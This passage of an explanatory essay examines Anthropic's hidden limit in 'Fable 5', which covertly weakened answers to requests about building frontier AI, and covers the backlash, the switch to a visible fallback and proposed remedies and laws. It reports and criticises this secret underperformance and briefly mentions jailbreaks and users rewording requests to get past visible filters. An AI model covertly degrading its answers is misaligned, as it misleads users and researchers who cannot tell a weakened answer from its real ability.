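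Anthropic described the hidden limit on page 13 of the system card. It covered requests about frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026) saved the original wording, which says that the safeguard would not switch to another model but would "limit effectiveness" in one of several ways:

- changing the prompt that the model receives
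- adding a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activations that pushes its behaviour in one direction
- applying a small amount of extra training that alters only a few of the model's parameters

Anthropic expected the 0.03 per cent of requests affected to come from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Anthropic gave more than one reason. The revised text of its *System Card* (2026) says the company feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It adds that Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. In press reports collected in Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, the company cites national security and the need to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States. These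 reasons are compatible, but only the fear of careless developers would justify limiting American rivals too.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, thought concealing a limit did more harm than imposing strict filters openly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that the visible cybersecurity and biology filters could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its power to impose them and consistent in doing so. He called only the hidden limit "damaging", and said it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion".

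Understanding AI reports a more practical worry, that academics could no longer benchmark Fable 5 reliably. A tester who gets a deliberately weakened answer records it as the best the model can do. When the model visibly falls back to Opus instead, the tester can count the fallback and report results with and without it, as Vals AI did.

The suspicion also spread to Anthropic's other safety claims. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

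Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive the reason for a refusal. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company explained why it had chosen invisible safeguards and called that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

It argued that a person who sees a block learns which words triggered it and can reword the request until it gets through. A visible filter therefore also has to catch many near variations, which takes time to build and blocks more harmless requests. People don't know when a hidden filter has been triggered, so it can be narrow, affect very few people by mistake and be ready sooner.

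This reasoning is sound, but it leaves out several problems. A well-funded AI developer, the target of the limit, could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's and notice the weak ones, particularly since the system card had announced the practice, but a student couldn't. Each mistake is also worse when the filter is hidden, because someone wrongly sent to Opus knows it and can try elsewhere, while someone who gets a weakened answer may build it into a project. Nobody outside the company could check the claim of "very few false positives", because the people affected didn't know they were.

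A change can damage trust even if it affects few requests. Only 300 requests in every million were affected, but anyone who got a poor answer to a question about AI engineering had reason to wonder whether theirs was one of them. Similarly, in the Replika experiment, a mere hint of a hidden change made users of an unchanged companion more uneasy.

Making the limit visible answered only one of the objections. Willison welcomed the reversal but wrote that it would be better to drop the whole category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while trying to stop everyone else. A notice on the screen doesn't change that. So showing users the limit can restore their confidence that an answer is what it appears to be, but it doesn't necessarily persuade them that the rule is fair.

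### Notice, reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Companies can limit the damage in several other ways, and which ones help depends on how sudden the change has to be. The table shows what users got in four cases.

| Change | Warning beforehand | What users could see | How the company eased it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes role play, February 2023 | None | Companions refusing, without explanation | Old version returned to earlier users after seven weeks |
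| Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | A passage in a 319-page document | Nothing when it took effect | Visible fallback announced the next day |
| Fable 5 suspended, June 2026 | None | A public statement | Model restored after 18 days |
| Fable 5's coding filter, July 2026 | Announced with the model's return | A notice when it blocked a request | Looser filter after two months |

**Notice** works well for planned changes, such as retiring a model or rewriting a usage policy. It gives people time to finish work and move, which is what some of the #Keep4o protesters wanted. It works much less well for urgent fixes, because announcing a new filter a month ahead gives attackers a month to exploit the gap. A company can still announce such a fix on the day it takes effect. Replika didn't even do that, so its users had to guess what had happened.

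**Published reasons** are useful if outsiders can test them. Others can check the claim "We have blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers reported" and may one day find that it is no longer true, but they can't test "We take safety seriously." Reasons also need to remain available after the document is edited. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced its description of the hidden limit and listed the change in a dated changelog at the front of the system card, but anyone who wanted the old text still needed a copy like Willison's.

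**Appeals** work better for bans and police reports than for blocked answers. A banned or reported user has a lot at stake, and a human reviewer can look at the whole record. Few people would wait days for a ruling on a single blocked question, so a button to report mistaken blocks is more realistic there, provided the company uses the reports to retrain the filter and publishes how often they are justified.

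Replika's remedy was to let users **return to the earlier version**, and the experiment suggests that this helps. But when the change was made for safety, going back also restores whatever the regulator objected to. Luka compromised by setting a signup cut-off date. People who had already built a relationship around the feature got it back, while newer users got the stricter app. A signup date doesn't show a user's age, so the compromise depended on Replika's new age checks. A company couldn't offer the old version after fixing a dangerous jailbreak, because attackers would choose it.

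**Trusted access** is for the people whose work a filter hinders most. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, life scientists could already apply for access to Mythos 5.1 in September, and security specialists would be able to do so "in the near future". For large businesses, Anthropic's code-scanning product is a partial substitute that doesn't require vetting individuals. It leaves the patches for a person to review, so the customer gets the defensive results without direct access to the model.

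Vetting favours researchers with an employer or university behind them over independent ones, and it requires applicants to hand over information about who they are. Neither of Anthropic's programmes was designed for the AI researchers who protested in June. Officials can also influence who gets access, as when Lutnick reserved the right to change which organisations could use Mythos 5. A trusted-access scheme makes strict public rules more bearable, but it gives the company, and sometimes the government, more say over who does advanced work.

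**Review dates** would help keep emergency limits from outliving the emergency. Lutnick's order ran until further notice. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it said it would try in the coming weeks to better separate misuse from legitimate requests, which gave customers no date to plan around. A company could announce that a new limit will lapse after, say, 60 days unless it publishes a reason to keep it. Attackers might wait for the deadline, but the company could renew the limit if the danger remained. Having to explain each renewal would make it harder to leave a crude filter in place out of inertia. Under a 60-day rule, Anthropic's July classifier would have come up for review at almost exactly the time the company eased it, so such a rule could be realistic.

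### Would a law make the rules steadier?

All of these remedies depend on the company's goodwill, and none of them constrains a government that wants a model taken offline the same day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene in releases, because regulators might approve only a few favoured companies. But it argues that if governments do intervene, companies need a predictable process with standards they know in advance, and that ad hoc decisions erode public trust.

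Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would replace improvised orders with a standing regulator inside the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all of them provide for evaluations of advanced models and a power to block dangerous ones, and leave stricter state laws in force. They differ in what a company would know beforehand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act doesn't set binding federal safety standards. A company could face a block without a fixed test that it had failed.
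- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval before an advanced model goes on sale. A refusal would then come before customers had built anything on the model, which would have spared them most of June's disruption.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

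Approval before release wouldn't prevent every sudden change, because people find jailbreaks after launch. Amazon's researchers reported theirs two days after Fable 5 came out. A law could still require the government to state its evidence, set a deadline for reviewing the decision and provide a quick route to court. These protections would matter more to customers than whether the regulator exists. Who runs the regulator would also matter, because the Commerce Department issued the June order and a new office there might answer to the same secretary.

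The Replika case is a reason not to expect too much from published laws. Italy's regulator was acting under one, with a stated maximum fine and 20 days to comply. But the company itself chose to make the removal abruptly, without explaining why, and to apply it worldwide. A law can make official demands more predictable, but unless it also covers how companies treat their users, people may still find that an app has changed without warning.
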